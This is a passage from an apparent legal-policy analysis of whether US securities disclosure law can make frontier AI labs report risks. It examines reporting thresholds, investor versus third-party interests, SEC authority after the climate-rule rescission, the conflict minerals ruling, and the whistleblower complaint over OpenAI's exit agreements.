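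Moini's argument is based on how many organizations now depend on the labs. An OpenAI outage on June 10, 2025 lasted about 12 hours and broke customer service tools that other businesses had built on its models. Moini says Congress created disclosure law in the 1930s mainly because private companies had grown influential enough to damage the wider economy, with investor protection as a side benefit. The usual account treats investor protection as the purpose, but Moini's gives a better reason to make a company report when it has few shareholders and many customers.

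Each trigger has gaps. Revenue is fairly easy to verify, but a lab that builds a powerful model and uses it only internally may have very little revenue. A private company's valuation comes from occasional deals with a few investors, who can choose terms that keep it under a limit. A lab can also be worth a great deal but employ few people. None of these triggers measures how dangerous a model is.

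Moini accepts this, and rejects securities law as a tool for AI safety, licensing or alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). In Moini's view, the reports would cover finances, contracts, governance and material risks, and safety rules would come from elsewhere. Strauss and colleagues want private labs to report, partly so that the AI-incident rules they propose would apply to those labs. The two proposals would cover many of the same companies, but with different requirements.

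Congress wrote the 2,000-holder limit and the exclusion of employees into the statute, so the SEC cannot repeal them on its own. The SEC has some power to redefine who is a holder of record, but it is trying to apply its full rules to fewer companies, so it seems unlikely to use that power to bring in more.

### Would reporting make private companies behave better?

Pollman (2020) argues in *Private Company Lies* that the law leaves fraud in large private companies mostly unpoliced. Rule 10b-5 covers private companies too, but lawyers and courts developed it almost entirely through cases about public ones. Investor class actions, which account for most enforcement against public companies, have been absent from private markets, and Pollman sees no sign that government enforcement has kept up with the growth of those markets. She argues for more public oversight and enforcement.

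Her main example is Theranos, a blood-testing start-up that investors valued at more than $9 billion. Employees said that it ran most of its tests on other companies' machines and that the few it ran on its own devices were unreliable. The SEC found that executives had told investors to expect more than $100 million in revenue in 2014, when the company made barely $100,000. Patients received faulty results, so the company endangered the public as well as deceiving investors.

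Pollman also describes WeWork, a shared-office company that private investors had valued at $47 billion. When it released information for a planned public offering in 2019, investors saw its losses and its management's conflicts of interest, and its valuation fell by 70 percent almost immediately. This is good evidence that a filing can reveal problems that private investors missed or tolerated. But those problems were about money and control, and investors might react much less to a weak safety test.

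Platt disputes the whole case for regulating "unicorns", private start-ups worth at least $1 billion. He argues first that public companies have dangerous incentives of their own. Since the collapse of Enron, a listed company, scholars have identified several features of public companies that encourage risky and illegal conduct. Forcing start-ups to go public might only replace one set of bad incentives with another.

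A listed lab could, for example, release a model too early because its managers fear missing a sales forecast. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a related reason for ruling out a listing in 2026. He cited safety and alignment work and called it an "ill-advised moment" to go public (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*). His decision may have changed little, because OpenAI's finance chief had told staff the month before that the company was aiming for 2027 and might list sooner if growth stayed strong (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI CFO Sarah Frier Tells Employees Not To Worry About Anthropic's IPO*).

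This objection applies less to Moini's plan, because a company that reports without listing has no daily share price to defend. But the plan would also lose some of the benefit of disclosure, because Strauss and colleagues expect the share price to be one of the main ways disclosure disciplines a lab. Private investors could still use the filings to demand better terms, but only when the lab next needed money.

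Platt next points out that reformers rely heavily on Uber and Theranos without showing that their reforms would have prevented much of the harm. He strongly doubts that they would have. He is probably right about some of the harm at Theranos, because a company willing to falsify laboratory records could also file a misleading description of its technology. But annual reports require audited accounts, and an auditor would have had a good chance of noticing that $100 million of revenue did not exist.

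Platt's third argument is that secrecy has benefits, and his case study is Moderna. The company was founded in 2010 and stayed private until December 2018. For most of that time it looked like the kind of unicorn that reformers worry about. It had no product on the market, had published very little peer-reviewed science, kept losing senior scientists, and had a chief executive known for extravagant claims. He argues that public reporting, easier trading of its shares and closer SEC attention could plausibly have disrupted Moderna's development and perhaps delayed its COVID-19 vaccine.

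The case shows that early disclosure can do harm, because outsiders may abandon a company whose research needs years to pay off. An AI lab that spent heavily on safety research before selling anything could suffer in the same way. But Moderna is only one company, which Platt chose after it had succeeded, and nobody can observe what would have happened to it under stricter rules. It had also been publicly traded for about a year when the pandemic began. More importantly, drug regulators reviewed the vaccine's trial results before the public received it, so its safety was examined despite the secrecy towards investors. American AI labs generally release models without comparable approval. Platt himself calls for weighing costs and benefits carefully and leaves every regulatory option open.

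### Which developers report now

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have been reporting companies for years, but they have filed few prompt reports about AI. Strauss and colleagues counted 9 to 14 AI-related 8-Ks from each company between November 2022 and September 2025.

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on May 20, 2026, and went public in June. It has since filed quarterly reports, including a *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the three months to September 30, and its first annual report is due by the end of March 2027. SpaceX also launches rockets and runs a satellite network, and it took in $7.8 billion in a single quarter, according to NPR's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026). An AI failure that an independent xAI would have had to disclose could therefore be immaterial to SpaceX.

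In October 2025, Strauss and colleagues wrote that Congress would need to reverse parts of the JOBS Act before their disclosure duties could apply to Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic became a reporting company without any such change, by going public. It submitted a confidential draft of its S-1 on June 1, 2026, which Anthropic (2026) said gave it "the option to go public", and published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. Its shares began trading on November 19 after it raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But Anthropic chose when to go public, and its models were already in wide use by then.

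OpenAI is still private. It submitted confidential draft IPO paperwork to the SEC in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), but the public cannot read the draft, and submitting it does not create a duty to report. On November 18, Altman repeated that OpenAI would go public at some point but gave no date, according to *Anthropic上市前夕 奥特曼重申OpenAI上市计划 此前曾因安全考量暂缓* (2026) on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney.

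The difference would matter if, for instance, hackers stole the files that make up a lab's best model. If the theft was material, Anthropic would have to report it promptly on Form 8-K. OpenAI would have no such duty under securities law, and it does not have to publish risk factors or audited accounts either. Microsoft's filings can provide a little of this information, but they have to cover only what matters to Microsoft's shareholders. The antifraud rules and Rule 21F-17 still apply to OpenAI.

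A lab based abroad that raises its money outside the United States and does not list there generally owes the SEC no reports, even if millions of Americans use its models. Foreign companies that do list in the United States usually file an annual report on Form 20-F and report news on Form 6-K, which mostly covers information they have already released or had to release elsewhere. The new 8-K item for AI incidents would not apply to these companies unless the SEC also changed Form 6-K. Look-through counting and lower thresholds would not help much, because a foreign lab can raise all its money outside the United States.

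## Whether disclosure to investors can protect third parties

Requiring every AI lab to make disclosures to investors would still leave third parties in a weak position. Third parties are people harmed by a company's AI who neither invest in the company nor have a contract with it, so they have no shares to sell and no vote at the annual meeting. Because only investors have these powers, using securities law for safety depends on investors wanting the same precautions as everyone else. Often they will not, because shareholders can lose no more than their investment, however much harm the company causes.

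### The $900 billion lab

Suppose a lab worth $900 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that does $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion. Shareholders are not personally liable to the victims, so they can lose at most $900 billion, and their expected loss is $9 billion. Other people bear the remaining $91 billion.

A safeguard that removed the risk would be worth up to $100 billion to society but only up to $9 billion to shareholders. If it cost $20 billion, well-informed shareholders who cared only about profit would turn it down. They would still turn it down if the possible accident were ten times worse, because the smaller accident would already wipe out their entire investment.

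The lab would very probably have to disclose this risk, since a 1 percent chance of losing the whole company matters to any investor. But it may never disclose a diffuse harm. Suppose the lab's chatbot is certain to spread false stories that do $10 of harm to each of 300 million people, or $3 billion in total. Nobody sues over $10, and few victims could show which model wrote the story they read. The shareholders' expected loss is therefore close to zero, so the lab could reasonably judge the harm immaterial and not disclose it. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies almost never disclosed risks of this type, and they suggest this is because a harm that falls on everyone leaves no particular person able to hold the company to account.

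A warned investor may also just pay less. Buyers who valued the lab at $900 billion before learning of the accident risk should value it at $891 billion afterward. Anyone who buys at the lower price has been fairly compensated for the danger and has no special reason to demand that the lab remove it, while the people who bear the other $91 billion receive no compensation.

The discount does put some pressure on the lab. If it sells new shares equal to a tenth of its value, it raises $89.1 billion instead of $90 billion, and its founders' and employees' shares lose value too. Managers therefore have a reason to remove the risk if doing so costs less than $9 billion. Disclosure would improve safety somewhat in this case, but far less than the public would want. The discount might also be hard to notice, because technology shares often move by 1 percent in a day for no obvious reason.

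### When harm to others costs the company money

Freiberg, Rogers and Serafeim (2020) give the usual reply in defense of financial materiality, that harm to others comes back to the company as fines, lawsuits and lost customers. In *Corporate Reporting*, the law professor Ann Lipton (2022) describes the theory behind the American system similarly. Shareholders are presumed to care solely about profits, so the system is meant to make antisocial conduct unprofitable. Regulators fine companies that break the law, consumers avoid harmful products, and employees leave for better-behaved competitors.

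The reply works well when the victims can be identified, the cause can be proved and the company can pay. A lab that sells a faulty medical model might face a 10 percent chance of $5 billion in claims. Its shareholders would then expect to lose about as much as the patients, so the two groups' interests would coincide.

| Type of harm | Expected harm to everyone | Shareholders' expected loss |
|---|---|---|
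| Provable injuries (10% chance of $5 billion) | $500 million | About $500 million |
| Catastrophe (1% chance of $10 trillion) | $100 billion | $9 billion |
| Diffuse harm ($3 billion, certain) | $3 billion | Close to zero |

The law could change the last row by letting a regulator fine the lab $3 billion for the false stories, since investors would then want to know about them. Allmendinger and colleagues likewise conclude that public authorities could make such harms financially material by holding companies to account. Larger fines would make much less difference in the case of the catastrophe, because no fine can take more than the lab has.

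The reply also assumes that people other than investors are already well informed. Regulators cannot fine a company for conduct they have not discovered, and customers cannot avoid a product because of dangers they do not know about. Investors will therefore ignore some harms until the public learns about them in another way.

### Investors who own everything

Many investors own a little of every large company, which gives them more to lose from an accident. Georgiev observes that fully diversified shareholders dominate today's markets. Disclosure can shift an advantage from one company to a competitor, but these shareholders own stock in both, so they should favor more disclosure than any single company does.

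Similar reasoning applies to accidents. Suppose that $4 trillion of the $10 trillion in harm would fall on other listed companies, and that the lab's shareholders owned all of those companies too. Their expected loss would be 1 percent of $4.9 trillion, or $49 billion, and the $20 billion safeguard would be worth buying. Households, governments and private businesses would still bear $6 trillion of the harm, so even these investors would undervalue safety, though by much less.

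Some diversified investors do ask for information about economy-wide risks. In August 2026, managers of public pension funds urged the SEC to keep its climate disclosure rules, arguing that the rules would provide valuable information that is not always available otherwise (Chemnick 2026, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*). However, it is harder for investors to act on such information than to ask for it, and diversified investors also own the companies that expect to profit from AI. A fund manager could reasonably conclude that a faster release is good for the whole portfolio.

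Investors who did want a lab to slow down would have few ways to make it do so. Shareholder proposals do not bind a company, although Attanayake (2026), in *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies*, notes that companies can feel pressure to take them seriously. Advocacy groups have used them to press for action on climate change, according to SEJ's *SEC Move Would Hinder Shareholders Pushing Companies on Climate Action* (2026). The SEC's proposal to rescind the shareholder proposal rule would therefore weaken diversified investors' influence over labs, which the argument depends on.

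Shareholders who care about other people may still support harmful strategies. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales explain why using a takeover bid, an example that *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, applies to AI companies. Suppose a share is worth $100 while a company behaves well, and a bidder who plans to run it badly offers $110. A shareholder with 100 shares would gain $1,000 by selling. She might gladly give up that money to prevent the harm, but her shares will almost certainly not decide whether the bid succeeds, so she does not feel responsible and sells. If most shareholders reason this way, the bid succeeds even though most of them dislike the result. Boards that want to keep control therefore have to adopt the profitable, harmful strategy before a bidder does. Hart and Zingales call this tendency "amoral drift".

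OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to protect their boards from this kind of pressure. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that they guarded against the wrong people, because employees and large suppliers also held stakes in the companies' future profits. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board. Better disclosure to investors would not obviously have changed this outcome.

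Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects. Those third parties cannot sue if the directors neglect them. Shareholders can, but courts usually defer to the directors. The chapter, written before Anthropic went public, found the same weakness in the trust that elects some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic's legal advisers had explained that the company and large groups of shareholders could sue the trustees. Shareholders might well sue trustees who cost the company money, though presumably not trustees who allowed an unsafe but profitable strategy.

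### The advantage of not knowing

Disclosure duties could also make third parties worse off by discouraging labs from looking for danger. Item 303 covers *known* trends and uncertainties. Suppose a lab's safety team proposes testing whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen. If the lab never runs the test, it may have nothing specific to disclose. If it runs the test and gets an alarming result, its lawyers have to decide whether the lab must tell investors, and a written report could become evidence in a later lawsuit. Managers could respond by cancelling the test or asking staff to discuss the results only in person.

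Legal scholarship on AI includes a parallel argument about tort law, which lets people sue for compensation when someone injures them. The prospect of liability can discourage frontier labs from investigating and disclosing poorly understood dangers, which is especially harmful because society relies heavily on the labs to discover them. On this view, tort law is in some respects counterproductive, because it rewards labs for not learning about the dangers of their systems.

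The incentive to avoid testing may be weaker in securities law than in tort law. A lab that discloses an alarming test result has largely answered the claim that it misled investors, but the disclosure does not stop an injured third party from suing. A risk factor that protects the lab from shareholder suits could also help a third party prove that the lab knew of the danger, so a lawyer who considers both kinds of suit may still prefer that nobody runs the test.

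Labs still have reasons to test their models. They need to know what the models do to improve and sell them, and large customers may ask for results. Item 303 also does not excuse managers who say they cannot estimate a known uncertainty. These incentives are strongest for faults that customers would notice and weaker for a model's ability to help a terrorist, which customers are unlikely to complain about.

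A rule that required specific tests would remove most of the advantage of not knowing, but the SEC now objects to rules with this kind of effect. In its *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), it complained that a duty to disclose greenhouse gas emissions "if material" in practice forces companies to measure emissions they may not otherwise track. A duty to disclose dangerous capabilities, if material, would invite the same complaint. The scholarship on tort law instead favors letting the models be investigated by government institutions or credibly neutral experts, whose findings would not depend on what a lab chose to look for.

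### Lipton's case for a separate audience

The public can read every filing on the SEC's website, which gives third parties some protection even if investors do nothing. Georgiev calls this the social function of disclosure. Some rules mainly serve to inform non-investors or start a public discussion, and he argues that the information can still be useful to investors.

Lipton accepts that filings have this wider readership but thinks these readers need separate rules. Lipton (2018) had earlier listed how disclosure benefits investors and markets. It deters fraud, helps investors price shares accurately, directs cheaper capital to promising businesses and stops insiders from profiting from what only they know. In *Not Everything Is About Investors*, she turned to the people this list leaves out. Many laws require companies to publish particular facts, but only federal securities law requires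 a general account of their operations. Regulators, competitors, employees and local communities have therefore long used filings that Congress designed for investors.

She argues that this arrangement is breaking down because looser rules on private fundraising let companies grow very large while the public knows little about them. Frontier labs fit this description. OpenAI's employees, its neighbors and the people whose writing it trained on lack the general account of the company that a listed company of the same size would have to publish.

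Her other complaint is that even when companies do report, investors can push managers to favor them at the expense of consumers and employees, because the government guarantees investors better information than anyone else gets. For example, a lab might disclose that safety testing costs it $5 billion a year and delays each release by two months. Shareholders could then press the lab to test less, while the public might never learn what the tests found. Disclosure designed only for investors could therefore leave third parties less safe than no disclosure would.

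Lipton shows that reformers proposed an alternative, general disclosure by corporations, in the Progressive Era of the early twentieth century and again in the 1970s. Both times, lawmakers redirected the proposals towards investors, expecting investors to stand in for society as a whole. She considers that compromise untenable now, and recommends openly recognizing other audiences and considering a disclosure system designed for them.

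She identifies what is missing from investor disclosure, but a separate system would be hard to design. "Material" has a workable meaning because courts can ask what a reasonable investor would want to know, and investors mostly care about money. No similar test exists for a group that includes a novelist, a hospital patient and a family living beside a data center. A rule that tried to satisfy all of them could produce very long reports that nobody used. A rule for AI could avoid part of this problem by listing the facts to be disclosed, such as test results and serious incidents, instead of relying on a general standard.

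Third parties would also need a way to act on what they read. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that accountability depends on whether the people who receive a disclosure can impose consequences. A resident who learned that a lab had found a dangerous capability could complain to a legislator or a journalist, or stop using the product, but could not make the lab do anything. Lipton's system would therefore most help those who already have some power over the company, such as regulators, unions and large customers.

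Another, newer difficulty for readers outside finance is that companies increasingly write with AI readers in mind, which Georgiev attributes to investment firms' use of software to trade on filings. Some companies avoid words that the software counts as negative, even if a human reader would not object to them. Large institutions can build tools to detect this, but ordinary readers must rely on less specialized ones.

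### Double materiality in European law

The European Union has gone further than the United States towards the kind of system Lipton wants. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) requires certain large and listed companies, including some based outside the EU, to report under standards that use double materiality. Georgiev describes the impact half of the test as broad. It covers actual and potential harms and benefits, over three time horizons, across the company's whole value chain, which includes its suppliers and customers as well as its own operations.

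A lab that had to follow this standard could not ignore the false stories just because nobody would sue. It would have to consider how serious the harm was, how many people it affected and whether it could be undone. For the $10 trillion accident, the lab would have to consider the whole $10 trillion, not just the $900 billion its shareholders could lose.

In February 2026, the EU adopted legislation that removed around 80 percent of companies from the directive's scope and postponed the deadlines, according to the SEC's rescission proposal. The SEC treats this retreat as evidence that such detailed rules do not work. In *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Risk Disclosure Rule*, an analysis from Harvard's environmental law program, Dewey (2026) responds that the reduced European rules still require specific figures on emissions and climate risks. In many respects, they require more than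 the American climate rule would have.

Europe retreated mostly because of cost and complexity. Those objections are weaker against a rule for a few very large AI developers than against one that covers thousands of ordinary companies. But the directive is not yet much of a template for AI disclosure. Its standards have no AI topic, so a developer would have to report harm from its models under headings such as consumers or workers, which would leave it plenty of room to say little.

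### Whether the SEC may require disclosure for other people's benefit

An American agency could not simply copy the European approach. The Securities Act requires registration statements to contain the 32 items listed in its Schedule A, including the company's business, capital structure and important contracts. The SEC may also require "such other information" as is necessary or appropriate in the public interest or for the protection of investors. Lawyers disagree about how much this wording lets the SEC require.

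In its May 2026 rescission proposal, the SEC took a narrow view of its authority to require disclosure. It now believes that any new requirement must resemble the items Congress listed and concern the company's business or financial characteristics. It reads "public interest" as the public's interest in well-functioning securities markets. It also says that "protection of investors" does not cover everything some investors would find useful, because that would let the agency demand information about almost any topic. The SEC quoted its own 1975 statement that it generally may not require disclosure solely to promote social goals unrelated to the securities laws.

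Dewey considers this reading too narrow. She points out that "such other information" is open-ended, and that the SEC has used its power broadly for decades. Between the 1960s and the 1990s, it began requiring companies to provide risk factors, information about environmental risks, management's discussion and analysis, and details of executives' pay in stock, none of which has a direct counterpart in Schedule A. She also disputes the SEC's claim that materiality is inherently financial, because courts have treated corporate governance, legal violations and damage to reputation as material too.

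Dewey has the better argument about information that investors use. If the SEC may require risk factors at all, it can presumably require a section on AI risks to the business. Her historical examples give less support to disclosure purely for third parties, because investors had an obvious use for nearly all of them. The 1975 statement is also a problem for advocates of such disclosure, because it shows that the SEC's view predates its present leadership. A future SEC that wanted labs to describe harm to third parties would be safer arguing that investors needed the information.

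Courts would make the final decision, and since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), they no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute. This could help challengers defeat an ambitious AI rule, but it also means that the SEC's present interpretation would not bind a court that found Dewey's more convincing.

### The conflict minerals ruling

Congress can remove doubts about the SEC's authority by ordering it to write a rule, as it did in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo were financing a war partly through trade in gold, tantalum, tin and tungsten. Congress told the SEC to make companies investigate whether their products contained such minerals and report what they found. The rule is one of the clearest American examples of using securities law to help people who own no shares. Its purpose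 was humanitarian, and the SEC acknowledged that it was not meant to produce measurable economic benefits for investors.

In a 2013 lecture, SEC chair Mary Jo White questioned whether mandatory securities disclosure was the right way to pursue safer mines and an end to atrocities in the Congo, as the SEC had been assigned to do. She called both "compelling objectives" that she shared as a citizen.

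The rule also faced a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects companies from some kinds of compelled speech. Companies that could not show that their minerals were free of links to the armed groups had to state, in their reports and on their websites, that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The National Association of Manufacturers sued, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for it in 2014. The court reconsidered the case after a related decision about meat labels and reached the same result, by two votes to one, in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015).

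The majority gave two reasons. First, it held that the lenient test courts use for compelled statements in advertising and on product labels did not apply to annual reports. The government therefore had to meet a stricter test and show that the rule would relieve the harm "to a material degree". The SEC could not do this. It had estimated that companies would spend $3 billion to $4 billion to start complying, but it had been unable to quantify the benefits. Some observers believed that the rule was weakening the armed groups, while others believed that it was putting Congolese miners out of work and driving them towards the rebels. (Later researchers have tried to measure the effects.)

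Second, the majority held that the rule would fail even the lenient test, which allows the government to compel only "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements. The judges reasoned that minerals do not fight wars, so the phrase "conflict free" is a metaphor about moral responsibility. They objected to making a company "confess blood on its hands" when it might sincerely believe it was not to blame.

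Judge Sri Srinivasan dissented. He saw the rule as an ordinary disclosure requirement and thought nobody would object if the law simply made companies disclose which country their materials came from.

The court struck down only the requirement to use the phrase. According to National Law Review, it left the rest of the rule intact, so companies still had to investigate their minerals and file reports. The majority also acknowledged that appeals courts disagree about how far the lenient test extends, so a court elsewhere in the country could decide a similar case differently.

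The wording of an AI disclosure rule would matter a great deal. If a rule made a lab describe its model as "not found to be safe for society", the required wording would closely resemble the phrase that the court rejected. A rule that made the lab publish the number of harmful answers per 10,000 would be much easier to defend as factual, although the lab could still dispute the definition of "harmful". Georgiev expects courts to uphold rules that make companies disclose how an issue affects their own business. Third parties have more need of rules about how a company affects other people, but those rules are more likely to require the company to accept a contested moral judgment.

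The first part of the ruling could be a bigger obstacle for an AI rule. If a court applied the stricter test, the government would need evidence that disclosure reduces the danger of accidents that have not yet happened.

### The climate rule

The SEC tried to address a large social risk without a specific order from Congress when it proposed its climate disclosure rule in March 2022. It adopted the rule on March 6, 2024, by three votes to two. The rule would have required companies to report how climate risks affected their strategy and finances, how their boards oversaw those risks, and what severe weather had cost them. Some larger companies would also have had to report their greenhouse gas emissions.

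Most of these duties depended on financial materiality, so the rule required much less of companies than European law does. Republican state officials, companies and industry groups still sued, arguing that the SEC had exceeded its powers. Environmental groups also sued, arguing that the rule did too little to protect investors. The combined cases went to the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court. On April 4, 2024, the SEC suspended the rule until the court decided.

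After the change of administration, the SEC voted on March 27, 2025, to stop defending its climate disclosure rule. In September 2025, the court hearing the challenges to the rule put the cases on hold and said it was the SEC's job to decide whether to keep, change or defend it. The SEC proposed to rescind the rule on May 29, 2026, and accepted comments until August 3. The rule has never taken effect, and no court has ruled on whether the SEC had the power to adopt it.

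Several of the SEC's arguments would also apply to AI. It contends that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to act on a question of "vast economic and political significance" (the major questions doctrine). It objects to singling out one type of risk, and it believes that existing rules already lead companies to disclose whatever is material. It also maintains that changing how companies operate is not its job unless Congress specifically directs it to. This last argument is central because people who want AI disclosure for the sake of safety want it in order to change how labs operate.

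Dewey warns that this approach could open any disclosure requirement that touches on a systemic risk to challenge. Even the modest recommendation by the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee that companies describe how their boards oversee AI could face objections. The SEC criticized the climate rule for requiring disclosure about board oversight of one particular risk, although its cybersecurity rules require something similar.

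The SEC's argument about cost is weaker for AI. The SEC estimates that rescinding the climate rule would save companies about $4.9 billion a year, but that figure covers almost every US public company. Its earlier estimate of the cost to each company ranged from under $197,000 to over $739,000 a year. Such an expense would be negligible for a frontier lab worth $900 billion, and only a few companies would have to pay it.

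Georgiev describes a more general bias in how agencies weigh these rules. The costs tend to look more real than the benefits, because companies can readily estimate what a disclosure will cost them, while the benefits are spread across many people and are nearly impossible to quantify. The bias would be particularly strong for a rule meant to prevent an AI catastrophe, because its main benefit would be the absence of an accident, and the people spared would have taken no part in the proceedings.

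States could act where the SEC will not. California's own climate disclosure requirements cover about 5,000 large companies, and the SEC has pointed to such state laws. But Dewey notes that a December 2025 presidential order seeks to override state laws on AI disclosure and AI liability. Weaker liability laws would also make investor disclosure less effective, because a lab that never has to pay for an injury has less reason to tell its shareholders about it.

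## The whistleblower complaint about OpenAI's employee agreements

A lab's employees usually learn about its dangers long before investors or regulators do, and federal law protects those who report what they know to the SEC. The SEC can enforce this protection without adopting new rules, even against labs that have never filed a public report. In 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to enforce it against OpenAI, but more than two years later, no result appears to be public.

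### What Rule 21F-17 forbids

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower program in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the SEC adopted Rule 21F-17 the next year. Under eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, nobody may do anything to "impede" a person who wants to contact the SEC's staff directly about a suspected breach of securities law. The ban covers enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to stop such communication, with an exception for certain agreements that protect what clients tell their lawyers. Once an employee has contacted the SEC, the rule also lets SEC staff talk to that employee without the consent of the company's lawyers.

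The prohibition begins with the words "no person" and does not mention listed shares or registration, so it covers private companies. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Sanctions Privately Held Company for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* reports that the SEC first used the rule against a private company in September 2023. The company was Monolith Resources, a Nebraska energy and technology business with 236 employees. Its separation agreements let departing employees file charges with government agencies but made them give up any reward for doing so. When the SEC (2023) announced the settlement, one of its regional directors warned that the rule binds "both private and public companies".

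The SEC can charge a company over restrictive contract language without showing that the company silenced anyone. Its first case over such language, in 2015, was against the engineering company KBR, which made witnesses in some internal investigations sign a confidentiality statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter with outsiders without approval from KBR's legal department. In *Companies Cannot Stifle Whistleblowers in Confidentiality Agreements* (2015), the SEC acknowledged that it knew of no case in which KBR had stopped an employee from reporting. It charged the company anyway, because such a restriction could discourage people from coming forward.

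This approach makes sense, because an employee who reads a threatening clause and keeps quiet leaves no evidence. But it also means that the SEC's orders don't show how many reports such clauses have prevented.

Few companies have contested the rule in court. National Law Review's *Does SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend to Any Person* questions how broadly "no person" can apply. Allen Matkins' *Still More On Whether The SEC Exceeded Its Authority* discusses whether the SEC had the power to adopt the rule and cites one New York federal decision supporting the SEC's authority.

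A court has ruled in at least one enforcement action, although Troutman Pepper Locke's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) states that every one has ended in a settlement. Proskauer reports that in 2021 a federal court in New York held that Collectors Coffee, an online auction platform for sports memorabilia, and its chief executive had broken the rule. They had entered into agreements that prohibited investors from talking to the SEC, and had then tried to enforce them. The SEC would have a harder case against a clause in an employment contract that nobody has enforced. Since *Loper Bright*, a court hearing such a case would not have to accept the SEC's reading of the statute.

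### The award behind the rule

The SEC pays people who voluntarily give it original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with more than $1 million in monetary sanctions, as Kramer Levin's *SEC Whistleblower Protection Rule Not Restricted to Employee Whistleblowers* explains. By statute, the award is 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. Whistleblowers also get confidentiality and can sue an employer who retaliates against them. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court limited this right to sue to people who have reported to the SEC, so an employee who raises a concern only with a manager does not have it.

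An award waiver is a contract clause in which an employee gives up any such reward. Suppose an employee thinks a report has a 10 percent chance of leading to a $50 million sanction, and would expect a fifth of the money. A 10 percent chance of that $10 million award is worth $1 million. That might make up for the risk of never working in the industry again, but an employee who has signed a waiver would take the same risk with no chance of an award.

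The SEC treats a waiver of whistleblower awards as an obstacle to reporting even if the contract expressly allows the employee to talk to the agency. Its orders call the awards "critically important financial incentives", according to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's Latest Enforcement Sweep*.

### The exit agreements

On May 17, 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives. She added that even admitting the agreement existed would violate it (quoted in Willison, 2024). Former employees who refused to sign the agreement, or who broke it, could lose all their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), which for many was likely worth millions of dollars.

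Sam Altman apologized the next day, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. A few days later, Piper (2024) published company documents that made this harder to believe. In April 2023, Altman had signed incorporation papers that gave the holding company for OpenAI's equity wide power to cancel former employees' stakes or stop them from selling. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter telling departing staff to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their equity. Kwon acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019.

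In two cases that Piper reviewed, OpenAI gave people only seven days to sign. One former employee refused and hired a lawyer. The company then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead warned that he would be barred from future sales of it. Because OpenAI was private, its staff could usually sell only when the company arranged a sale, so anyone barred from those sales might hold valuable equity without being able to turn it into cash.

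OpenAI said it had noticed the problem in February 2024, but Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fallout* (2024) points out that the company was still using the terms on April 29. Mowshowitz credits Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, with exposing the agreements. Everyone before him had signed and so could not talk about them.

On May 23, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also said it would drop non-disparagement terms from its exit papers and release people from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Mowshowitz doubted that the promise was legally binding and noted that OpenAI still controlled who could sell their equity.

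The securities question was whether these contracts got in the way of people who wanted to talk to the SEC. Most of the anger in May was about promises not to criticize the company in the newspapers, and such promises do not break Rule 21F-17.

### The complaint and the letter to Gensler

One or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a formal complaint with the SEC and attached copies of OpenAI's agreements. The details of the complaint are confidential, so most of what the public knows about it comes from a seven-page letter that the whistleblowers' side sent to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, on July 1, 2024. The Washington Post obtained the letter from a congressional source and reported on it on July 13. Senator Chuck Grassley's office also gave a copy to the Associated Press and said that legally protected whistleblowers had supplied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers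 ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

The letter alleges four violations, which the whistleblowers' law firm lists in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they could give confidential information to federal authorities.
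- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential.
- Employees had to waive whistleblower awards.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) summarizes the accusation more strongly than the list does, as a ban on telling the SEC about securities violations. Apart from the waiver, the list describes broad restrictions that would have covered communication with the SEC because they had no exception for it.

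Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a nondisclosure agreement and to fine the company for all the improper ones. He also wanted OpenAI to tell past and current employees about the violations and about their right to report.

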